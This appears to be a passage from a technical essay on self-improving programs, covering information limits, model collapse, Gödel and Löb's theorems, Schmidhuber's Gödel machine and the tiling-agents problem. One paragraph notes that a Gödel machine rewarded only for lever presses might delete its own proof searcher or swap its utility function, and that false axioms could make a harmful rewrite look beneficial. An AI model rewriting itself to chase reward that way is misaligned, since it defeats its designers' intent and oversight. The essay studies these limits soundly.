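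Adding axioms to a theory can raise its limit L, but by at most about the number of bits in the new axioms. A line of successors that receives no input can therefore raise L only about as fast as it raises K. This restriction on L does not bound proof strength in general. For example, an axiom stating that a certain random string has a very high K raises L but may help prove little else of interest.

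### Sources of new information

The bound no longer applies once a program receives something it could not have computed. Random changes, such as the mutations on von Neumann's tape, are the simplest case. A parent that copies 1,000 coin flips into its successor will almost certainly add at least about 990 bits. Those bits contain no information about any task, so something still has to select the useful changes.

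Data from the environment can add information relevant to a task. Mahoney estimated that people can learn about 10^9 bits, while the human genome contains only about 10^7. By these figures, nearly all of what an adult knows comes from outside the genome.

Test results add information too, but slowly. A pass-or-fail test supplies at most one bit. In Lu's example of eight hidden rules, three yes-or-no replies were just enough to identify the right one. A result adds to K only if the parent could not have computed it alone. A laboratory measurement can therefore add to K, but the result of a chess game between two copies of a deterministic program cannot, because it follows from the program and the rules. The chess result can still help improve the successor by revealing a consequence that the parent had not yet computed.

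*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) proposes a mathematical basis for systems that keep extending themselves. Its main theorem requires the algorithmic information in a system's history eventually to exceed 2 log *n* after *n* steps. To meet this requirement, the paper assumes that the extensions keep adding information that no fixed program could compute from the earlier history. A program without input eventually fails the requirement, because the information in its history grows only to about log *n* + 2 log log *n* bits. The new information therefore has to come from outside, and the theorem does not show how a closed system could produce it.

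### The data processing inequality

Statistics has a similar limit, which concerns information about something in particular. The *mutual information* I(W; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, X the data collected about it, and Y anything produced from X without further access to W. The *data processing inequality* states that

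I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

Random changes can raise the K of a successor, but they add no information about W. If Y is a model trained on data X, or text that such a model writes, Y cannot contain more information about W than X does.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a simple example to show what the inequality leaves open. Somewhere in a row of *n* boxes is a single 1, and the row identifies its position completely. A learner with time to open only *b* boxes gains on average

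log *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log(*n* − *b*) bits.

With eight boxes, the learner gains 2 bits on average by opening four, and the full 3 bits by opening seven. The information in the row stays the same, but more work makes more of it available. A successor that computes more can therefore extract more usable information than its parent from the same data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related limit on the design of predictors. If designers add little new code and otherwise use existing knowledge and random choices, their predictor will very probably contain little new information about the data, and so will not do much better than a universal predictor with the same knowledge. But the universal predictor weighs every possible program, which no real computer can do. The theorem does not rule out large improvements in any system that falls well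 short of the universal predictor.

### Models trained on their own output

*The Mirror Loop* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that a language model which only rereads and revises its own answers keeps applying the same function, so it settles at a fixed point and cannot learn, even if it is a perfect reasoner. This does not follow. Long division also repeats the same steps without new data, and it produces digits that nobody had written down. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, but it may compute a great deal first, and it may end in a cycle instead of a fixed point. The claim is more plausible when the first answer is already the best the model can give.

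Zenil and colleagues give a more careful argument about training a successor on its parent's output. Let Q be the parent's probability distribution over texts, and R the successor's. If the training only rewards R for predicting samples from Q, the average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the randomness in the parent's own output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its parent, and any difference counts as an error, even one that people would call an improvement.

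Even a copy deteriorates when the number of samples is limited. Zenil and colleagues consider a process that draws *N* samples from a distribution and uses their frequencies as the next distribution. They measure diversity by the chance that two random draws differ. Each round multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/*N*, so with 1,000 samples per round, about 37% of the initial diversity is expected to remain after 1,000 rounds. The process models only resampling, not neural network training, but it isolates one cause of *model collapse*, the deterioration researchers have measured in networks trained on earlier networks' output. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that such deterioration would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

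A small amount of outside data can prevent this drift. Suppose that there is no sampling error and that real data makes up a share 1/(*t* + 2) of the training mixture in round *t*, counting from zero. The share shrinks towards zero, but so does the error, and after 99 rounds only a hundredth of the initial error is left. If the share is 1/(*t* + 2)² instead, about half of the initial error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that the share of outside data must always stay above some minimum.

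They also accept that a system can improve on data that is almost entirely its own, as long as an independent evaluator selects what it learns from. A proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and timing a rewritten program can show whether it runs faster. They do not count the recent AI systems Fable and Astra as purely statistical language models, so their argument about imitation does not directly apply to them. An evaluator can be useful without containing much information. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but they determine the result of every game, and a program that plays against itself can use those results to improve.

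## Successors that can prove more than their makers

A program that receives no input can add very little algorithmic information to its successors, but each one can still prove more than the last. The simplest construction lengthens a list of functions, and a similar one adds axioms to a theory of arithmetic. Both follow a fixed procedure, so a machine can apply them to its own description.

### Extending a list of functions

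A *total* function has a value for every input. Suppose that a machine M prints an endless list of programs f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and that each computes a total function of the whole numbers from 1 upwards. *Diagonalisation* gives a total function that is missing from the list:

g(*n*) = fₙ(*n*) + 1.

To compute g(*n*), a program runs M until the *n*-th program appears, runs that program on *n* and adds 1. If the list begins with the four functions below, the calculation uses the numbers in bold:

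| *n* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(*n*) = 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| f₂(*n*) = *n* | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| f₃(*n*) = *n*² | 1 | 4 | **9** | 16 |
| f₄(*n*) = 2^*n* | 2 | 4 | 8 | **16** |
| g(*n*) | 6 | 3 | 10 | 17 |

The function g differs from every fₙ at *n*, so it cannot be on the list. M's description is enough to write a program for g. A fixed procedure can therefore turn any such M into a successor that prints the program for g first, and then everything that M prints. Diagonalising again gives a function missing from the successor's list. This function starts 7, 6, 4, 17, and a third machine can add it.

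One concrete M lists every program in a language where the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. M can recognize these programs by checking their grammar, and all of them halt. An ordinary computer can compute the resulting g, but no program in the language can.

This is consistent with the limit on universal machines, which can run every program, including those that never halt, and so can run the program for g whether or not it is on M's list. The successor gains one more program that is certain to halt on every input. No machine can list programs for all the total functions without including some that fail to halt on certain inputs.

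### Ammon's "creative" systems

Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, draws from diagonalisation the much larger conclusion that no machine specified in advance can model a system that can carry out this reasoning and interact with other machines. If someone proposes a Turing machine as a complete model of the functions such a system can construct, the system can use that machine's list to construct a function missing from it. Ammon argues that the Internet is already such a system.

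However, the procedure that constructs g is itself a program, as Ammon acknowledges. One fixed Turing machine can read the description of any M and write the program for the missing function, so its outputs differ because its inputs do. If it receives no input and keeps extending its own list, a single machine can print the list of all the functions it ever adds, and diagonalisation produces a function missing from that list too.

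Ammon calls a system "creative" if it can find values of functions that no Turing machine computes. Diagonalisation does not produce such a system, since every g is computable. Case criticises similar attempts to prove from Gödel's theorems that people are not machines in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*. In his view, many of them amount to "I know an algorithm; therefore, I'm not a machine." Ammon is right that nobody can fully describe in advance a system that keeps receiving unpredictable input, but the novelty then comes from the input.

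### Assuming that arithmetic is consistent

A formal theory consists of axioms that a machine can list and rules of proof that a machine can check. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. Given unlimited time, a machine can go through all possible proofs in PA and print every theorem.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such theories. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, states them for any consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list:

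- The theory is incomplete, which means that it can neither prove nor disprove some statement.
- The theory cannot prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a self-reference like the one in Kleene's recursion theorem. For a theory F, Gödel constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This argument is simple enough to formalise in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

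Con(F) is the statement that F is consistent. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson restates it as the claim that a machine will run forever if it checks all the proofs in F and halts only when it finds one of 0 = 1. If F is consistent, this claim is true, but F cannot prove it. The theory F + Con(F), which adds Con(F) as an axiom, can prove it immediately. The new axiom changes which statements have proofs but not which are true.

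A parent that searches for proofs in PA can therefore build a stronger successor in three steps:

1. It reads the list of axioms in its own description.
2. It writes Con(PA) as a statement about whole numbers, using a code that gives each proof a number.
3. It prints a copy of its description with this statement added to the axioms.

The successor proves everything the parent proves, and also Con(PA) and its consequences. The parent cannot prove the new axiom, which matters if the parent must justify a change before making it.

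The step is safe only if the parent's theory is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) states the gain in strength for sound theories. Consistency alone is not enough. Aaronson gives the example of a "self-hating" theory, which adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent. It proves more than PA, but some of what it proves is false.

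The self-hating theory proves that PA contains a contradiction, and therefore that its own larger set of axioms does too. A successor that also assumed those axioms to be consistent would be worse, because it would contradict itself. Proving more theorems is therefore an improvement only if the added theorems are true.

### Generations of theorem provers

In 1964 John Myhill connected this kind of improvement with self-reproduction. According to Case, Myhill's paper considered machines that build mirror images of themselves and machines that evolve deterministically, with each generation a better automatic theorem prover than the one before.

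One way to build such a line is to adapt von Neumann's design. The extra part D would be a theorem prover, and the controller would add a consistency statement to D's axioms in the description before the copier and constructor use it. The offspring would then have a stronger theory and the same procedure for extending it. Von Neumann relied on accidents to change the tape, but here the controller would make the change as part of reproduction.

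In a 1974 paper prompted by Myhill's, Case studied lines of machines in which each machine determines its offspring. He showed that for any number *n* there are *n* + 1 different machines, each of which builds the next, with the last building the first again. There are also lines in which the descendant after *n* generations is sterile, although it has the same computing ability as all its ancestors in the line. Other lines continue forever without repeating a machine.

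A counter in the machine's description can illustrate all three patterns. Each machine normally gives its offspring a counter one higher than its own. If the machine with counter *n* instead resets its offspring's counter to zero, the line repeats. If that machine builds nothing, the line ends. If every machine raises the counter, it rises forever.

Case compared these lines with living things. The jellyfish *Aurelia* alternates between an attached polyp and a free-swimming form, and some parasites go through a cycle of three forms in different hosts. He found no organism with a longer cycle, although the theory allows any length, and he asked biologists why. He also suggested that engineers could design organisms for pest control whose descendants would be sterile after a set number of generations, so that the organisms would die out if they became pests themselves.

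In Case's construction, the designer can assign computing abilities to the machines in advance by any computable rule. Self-reproduction alone therefore allows successive theorem provers to get weaker as easily as stronger. There is also no general test for whether a line of machines will eventually end. Each generation could run one more step of some program and pass on the record, with the line ending only when the program halts. A test that could tell whether the line ends would then solve the halting problem.

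Let T(0) be PA, and let T(*n*) be the theory after *n* rounds of adding a consistency statement. Each round produces a theory that proves more than the last but requires very little extra information. By the bound on successive generations, a million rounds add fewer than 29 bits plus a constant.

A single program can also print the axioms of every generation by repeating the procedure forever. The combined theory, T(ω), proves everything that any generation proves. If T(ω) is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, Con(T(ω)). So although the generations improve without end, none of them proves this statement, which someone could add to T(ω) as an axiom in one step.

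### Turing's progression

Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, had examined in 1938 what happens if the process continues past this point. The *ordinals* extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. The theories follow the same pattern:

- T(0) is the initial theory.
- T(α + 1) is T(α) together with Con(T(α)).
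- At an ordinal such as ω or ω·2, which has no immediate predecessor, the theory combines the axioms of all the earlier ones.

Turing's version adds somewhat more at each step. For each statement A of a certain form, it adds the axiom "if the earlier theory proves A, then A", which is called a *reflection principle*. Consistency is the special case where A is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the axiom implies that the earlier theory does not prove it.

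Since Gödel had shown that no single theory proves every truth of arithmetic, Turing asked whether a progression of theories could. He gave a partial answer for Π₁ statements, which say that every whole number has some property that a machine can test for any given number. Fermat's last theorem and the claim that a given program never halts can both be written in this form. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ statement, there is a version of T(ω + 1) that proves it.

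The theorem covers different versions of T(ω + 1) because T(ω) has infinitely many axioms. A statement that T(ω) is consistent has to refer to a program that prints those axioms, and many programs print the same list. Walsh points out that T(ω + 1) is therefore not determined until someone chooses an encoding.

### How the encoding supplies the answer

Aaronson gives a short program that shows how this choice produces Turing's result. Let M be a program that in fact never halts. The program P prints axioms as follows:

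1. Print the axioms of T(0).
2. For each *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, run M for *t* steps. If M has not halted, print Con(T(*t*)). If it has halted, print Con(Q), where Q is the theory whose axioms P prints.

P can refer to its own output by the recursion theorem. Since M never halts, P prints the correct axioms for T(ω). If M did halt, Q would include its own consistency as an axiom and so would be inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. So if Q is consistent, M never halts. This reasoning is simple enough to formalise in the theory, so Q + Con(Q), a version of T(ω + 1), proves that M never halts.

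The statements Con(T(0)), Con(T(1)) and so on contribute nothing to this proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains that the proof reaches ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage at which the progression allows an unusual encoding. With an unusual encoding of T(0), one step would be enough. For example, a program could print the axioms of PA and add 0 = 1 if M ever halts. Since M never halts, the program prints only PA's axioms, but the statement that the program's axioms are consistent implies that M never halts.

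To accept P as a correct encoding of T(ω), a mathematician must already know that M never halts, which is what the theory was supposed to prove. Turing recognized this and called his completeness theorem "of no value". He noted that one could prove Fermat's last theorem this way, but only by assuming it is true when choosing the encoding.

A machine cannot solve the problem by testing whether each description of an ordinal is correct, because Turing proved that no general method can do this. If there were one, a machine could use it to list all the correct descriptions, and another program could then describe an ordinal larger than any on the list. That description would be correct but missing from the list, which is a contradiction. An incorrect description can make the first theory in a sequence assume the consistency of the whole sequence, and the resulting theories are inconsistent.

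Machines can still use particular encodings that people have shown to be correct, including simple ones for ω·2, ω² and many larger ordinals. Turing hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of mathematics to recognising correct encodings. He called this ability "intuition" and contrasted it with "ingenuity", the skill of finding a proof within fixed rules. Given enough time, a machine can do without ingenuity by searching every possible proof, but it has no similar general substitute for intuition.

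### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that his kind of progression could prove every truth of arithmetic, not just the true Π₁ statements. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. Everything these theories prove follows from PA together with all the true Π₁ statements. The progression adds axioms of the form "if the earlier theory proves A, then A". If the earlier theory proves A, the axiom adds nothing new. If it does not, "the earlier theory does not prove A" is a true Π₁ statement, and the axiom follows from it. Some truths of arithmetic do not follow from PA and the true Π₁ statements, so the progression never proves them.

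Feferman then used a stronger axiom, *uniform reflection*. For each property A(*x*), it states that for every number *x*, if the earlier theory proves A(*x*), then A(*x*) is true. A theory may prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on separately without proving that A holds for every number. If the successor can prove that the earlier theory proves each of these cases, it can use uniform reflection to prove that A holds for every number.

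With this step, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof in some version of some theory in the progression. Feferman's construction needs only ordinals below ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found a simpler proof, in which the information that the statement is true again comes from the choice of encoding. For any statement S, they construct a computable ordering that has an infinite descending sequence exactly when S is false. Repeating uniform reflection along this ordering produces a theory that proves induction works along it, and S follows.

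They also found how long the progression has to be, which depends on the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is" in the statement to be proved. "For every number there is a larger prime" has two blocks. An ordering of length ω^*n* + 1 is enough to prove any true statement that starts with "for every" and has 2*n* + 1 blocks. But for every *n* ≥ 1, some true statement with only 2*n* blocks has no proof along any ordering of length ω^*n* or less. When *n* = 1, every true statement with three such blocks has a proof at length ω + 1, while some with two have none at length ω.

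Feferman's theorem does not provide a way to discover these truths, because recognising a correct encoding that proves a statement is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem also does not establish that one version of the progression proves everything. Feferman's 1962 paper did show that encodings can be chosen along the ordinals so that the theories together prove every true Π₁ statement. But Aaronson reports that Feferman and Clifford Spector then showed that some choices fail, and that any choice that works is more complicated than the set of all correct encodings, so no computer program could make it.

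Pakhomov and colleagues regard the theorem as a negative result about measuring proof strength. The number of steps before a theorem appears does not measure how strong it is, because a contrived encoding can make a difficult theorem appear early. With the ordinary encodings mathematicians use, the number of steps does track strength. Walsh describes a related pattern among theories that arise in practice, from weak arithmetic to set theory. These theories fall into a single order when ranked by whether one theory's consistency implies another's, although logicians can construct artificial theories that are not comparable. Nobody has a precise definition of a "natural" theory that would explain this pattern.

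A successor can gain far more strength by adopting one of these richer theories than by adding consistency statements one at a time. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA and every T(*n*) are consistent. A parent that works in PA can print a theorem prover for set theory if the parent's description includes the axioms. But if set theory is consistent, the parent cannot prove that it is.

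## Whether a machine can prove that its successor is better

A parent can build a better successor without being able to verify that it is better. Verification requires an evaluator, and the most reliable kind is a proof. Two theorems from the 1950s, by Henry Rice and Martin Löb, limit what a parent can prove about its successors.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. "Prints 4 on input 2" is such a property, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no machine can decide for every program whether that program has it.

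The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose that a program's score depends only on its answers, that some program B scores higher than the parent, and that a program which never answers does not. For any program *p* and input *x*, someone can write a candidate C that works as follows:

1. Run *p* on *x* and discard the output.
2. Then do whatever B does.

If *p* halts on *x*, C gives the same answers as B and is better than the parent. If *p* does not halt, C never answers and is no better. A machine that could always decide whether a candidate is better would therefore solve the halting problem. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any score of this kind and any threshold that some programs reach and others miss. An evaluator that always gives a verdict must therefore misjudge some candidates.

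The argument fails if the score comes from a fixed list of tasks with a time limit for each, because the parent can run C on every task and count the correct answers. But this may take too long. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that an agent whose goal is to collect reward over its whole life could try only one program this way, because the trial would last its whole life.

Many particular improvements are still provable despite Rice's theorem. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time can be rewritten to compute *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A short proof by induction shows that the two versions always agree, and when *n* is a million, the new one needs three operations instead of about a million. A parent can therefore require a proof of improvement before accepting a candidate. It will miss some good candidates, but it will never accept a bad one if its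 axioms are true.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows this policy. It runs two programs side by side. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, deals with the environment. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the machine's software, including the problem solver and the searcher itself. In the standard version, the machine's utility at time *t* is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

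u = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step. The searcher starts with six kinds of axiom:

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | The environment follows some computable probability distribution |
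| Arithmetic and probability | The standard rules for expected values |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 at the start |
| Utility | The formula for u |

The initial-state axioms describe the machine's own software, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible without an infinite regress. A rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. They can add axioms and apply rules of inference, but no instruction lets them add an invalid line.
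2. A proof technique also writes a program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*. For some time *t*₁, this theorem states that u is higher if the machine switches to *switchprog* at *t*₁ than if it does not.
4. If enough time remains before *t*₁, the machine waits until then and hands control to *switchprog*, which can rewrite all the software.

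The searcher gives short proof techniques more time than long ones. If some technique would find a proof in *f* steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times *f*. The constant can be huge. For a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, it is roughly 10^20. The machine can later reduce the constant by rewriting the searcher, but first it has to find a proof that the rewrite is useful.

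Proof techniques can also use observations. One instruction turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem stating what they were at that time. Schmidhuber included it partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

### What the guarantee covers

The target theorem compares making a rewrite now with continuing the search, including any rewrites the search might find later. Proving the theorem therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite *globally optimal*. In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan a perfect route, but it may be able to prove that leaving at once is better than planning further.

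The "globally optimal" guarantee covers the effects of a rewrite on all later rewrites, so the machine does not need a separate evaluator for changes to its proof searcher. The new program is not necessarily the best possible one, since a different searcher or stronger axioms might have led to something better. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. If the environment rewards only lever presses, the machine might delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster.

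Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but its conclusion holds only if they are true. False axioms about the environment, like the "self-hating" theory of arithmetic, can be consistent and still prove falsehoods, such as that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. Axioms that assign probabilities to many possible environments reduce this risk, but the real environment still has to be among them.

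Schmidhuber also acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove any target theorem, and that a machine with limited time and memory misses every improvement whose proof is too long for it. He argues that people cannot do much either if no proof exists. That is doubtful, because people often adopt a change after trying it out, without proof that it will help.

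Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which useful theorems a practical version should start with as axioms instead of proving them from scratch. He and Bas Steunebrink later published *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, but in 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the design as notoriously difficult to implement. They also proved that a program which simulates itself makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine if its evaluator accepts only proofs of target theorems, but this result does not make the proofs easier to find.

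### Löb's theorem

The machine may find it hard to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, though Schmidhuber suggests that this might be easy. A faster searcher finds rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they are, the machine seems to need to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true. Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself in general.

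Let T be PA or any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can list, and write □A for "T proves A". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

By the kind of self-reference that Gödel used, there is a statement S that T proves equivalent to □S → A. Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then:

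1. From the definition of S and the first two facts, T proves □S → (□□S → □A).
2. By the third fact, T proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □A.
3. With the assumption □A → A, T proves □S → A.
4. This last statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By the first fact it also proves □S, and then line 3 gives A.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares the proof of Löb's theorem to a paradox in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and is valid. When A is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem gives Gödel's second theorem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the result as a limit on trust, since a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement.

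### Why a parent rejects its equals

Suppose a parent acts only when it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same policy but uses a theory T′ for its proofs. The parent can read in the successor's code that the successor takes an action *b* only after proving in T′ that *b* is safe. To approve the successor, the parent must prove in T that for every action *b*, if T′ proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

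The parent can prove this if T′ is sufficiently weaker than T. Set theory, for example, proves that everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true. But if T′ is T itself, Löb's theorem implies that a proof of this in T would let T prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. A parent with true axioms therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. A stronger T′ does not help, because it proves everything that T proves.

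Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the paper, explains that *tiling* refers to the repeating, tile-like pattern that forms when agents approve the construction of very similar agents.

The parent could avoid the problem by working out everything the successor will do and proving each action safe, but it would then have to do all the successor's computation in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. They called this requirement the *Vingean principle*.

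The obstacle is smaller if the parent only compares itself with the successor. Schmidhuber also considers a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that switching be no worse than not switching. A machine using this rule can accept a rewrite that provably leads to the same results, whether or not those results are good.

### Weaker successors and endless chains

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if any harm would appear at a definite step of a computation. The theory can then prove that a harmful action causes harm, since the proof only has to follow the computation to that step. If the theory is consistent, it cannot also prove the action safe. T(10) is the theory after ten rounds of adding consistency statements to PA. It proves that T(9) is consistent, so a parent that uses T(10) can approve a successor that uses T(9). That successor can approve one that uses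 T(8), and so on down to T(0), which is PA.

The line ends even if it starts at an infinite ordinal, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A parent with T(ω), for example, has to choose some T(*n*) for its successor, which leaves at most *n* more steps. Unlike the parents in the lines of ever stronger theorem provers, each parent here can prove that its successor's axioms are consistent, but each generation can prove less than the one before.

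Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for chains of theories that don't get weaker from one theory to the next. In one design, the theories F₀, F₁, F₂, … are equally strong, and each assumes that the next proves only truths. The simple version fails because raising every index by one turns a proof in F₀ into a proof in F₁. Since F₀ assumes that F₁'s theorems are true, it can prove that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

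In the repaired version, the assumption in Fₙ applies only if *n* is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. F₀ can check this condition for any particular *n* but cannot prove it for all *n* at once, so raising the indices no longer works. The chain never ends, and the theories are consistent if set theory is. But F₀ still proves that the condition fails for some *n*, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. An agent that used F₀ would accept this statement, which nearly all mathematicians believe to be false.

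Their other design, *parametric polymorphism*, adds an unknown whole number κ to the theory. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement, the parent can conclude the same statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, when the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. This decrease does not end the line of agents, according to a reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, because the agents never learn the value of κ and can always build another agent of the same kind. The design's weakness is that it is unclear what κ refers to, or why an agent should accept axioms about it.

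### Reasoning about smarter agents

In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how an agent could trust a smarter version of itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes two opposite ways this trust can fail. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem. One that trusts its future self without any reason is usually consistent, but it can put off a task for ever, a problem called the *procrastination paradox*. For example, if it has to press a button once, it may conclude each day that it can wait until tomorrow, since its future self will make sure the button gets pressed.

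The results of this research apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as *satisficers*, which aim for an outcome above some threshold. A satisficer can approve a successor that is good enough without showing that it is the best available, or even better than its parent.

### Checking each proof

Nik Weaver replied to the tiling paper later in 2013 with *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, which distinguishes between a second agent that acts for itself and one that leaves the acting to the first. The problem is much easier in the second case, because the second agent can send its proofs to the first, which checks each one before acting. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because it limits trust in proofs that the first agent has not seen.

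The equivalent for a machine that rewrites itself is to forbid changes to the code that checks proofs and permits actions, while allowing the rest to change freely. The proof searcher could then become much faster or cleverer without any general proof that its methods are sound. However, the machine can never improve the protected code or adopt stronger axioms there.

Weaver also proposed a solution for successors that act for themselves, which replaces "provable" with "assertible", a concept that follows different rules. In particular, his logic does not assume that every statement either is assertible or is not. Systems of this kind can in effect verify their own soundness, but the parent has to use an unfamiliar logic.

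*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem from proof to knowledge and belief. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers often model agents with logics that satisfy the three conditions in Löb's proof, where □A means that the agent knows or believes A. The paper shows that several standard logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle. Any logic that allows such sentences and escapes Löb's theorem must give up at least one of the three conditions, so its agents will sometimes fail to draw seemingly obvious conclusions about their own beliefs.

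### Probabilities instead of proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that considers its successor's conclusions very likely but not certain may therefore avoid the obstacle.

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An agent's probabilities pass the classical test if no bookmaker could offer bets that the agent would accept and that would lose it money whatever happened. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker with unlimited time could work out answers that the agent has not reached. Logical induction requires only that such bets not be easy to find, as measured by the length of the betting strategy and the computation it needs.

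*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes two remaining problems with the framework. Its probabilities can be almost anything early in the process, and it does not support a suitable theory of how to choose actions. Attempts to add such a theory have not produced a tiling theorem.

They proved some simpler results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the first, before observing anything, the agent chooses a policy that specifies its response to every possible observation. An ordinary policy can match any self-modifying policy by acting from the start as the modified agent would. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, the agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent makes only one choice, so the result is of little help in understanding trust in later choices.

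In a more realistic version, the agent chooses each response separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and, the second time, cannot remember which it pressed first. It receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. Green is the better choice only if the agent believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that its other press is green. An agent that expects its other press to be red will press red, and would gain from a modification that forced it to press green both times.

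Demski and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, and then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent expects at least as much from its best later choice as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. They describe their results as sketches and consider the assumptions too strong to be realistic.

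Even with better assumptions, theorems of this type would show only that an agent has no reason to change itself. A parent that has found a possible improvement needs a result that identifies which changes make it better.

### Proof or testing

Most self-improving systems that people have built use tests rather than proofs. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on learners that modified themselves under a *success-story algorithm*. From time to time, the algorithm undid any modification that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The method solved a complex task without proving anything about future reward. Zhang and colleagues find the same approach in recent AI agents that rewrite their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scores each new version on programming tasks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) still cites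 Fallenstein and Soares, but the newer systems it lists improve through methods such as self-play and evolving prompts.

A test can miss faults. If a candidate fails on 1% of inputs, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures assume that the tests resemble later use. A program that works correctly for a year and then fails will pass any test shorter than a year. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) analyses self-improvement with an ideal score and leaves open what happens when the score is biased, noisy or inconsistent.

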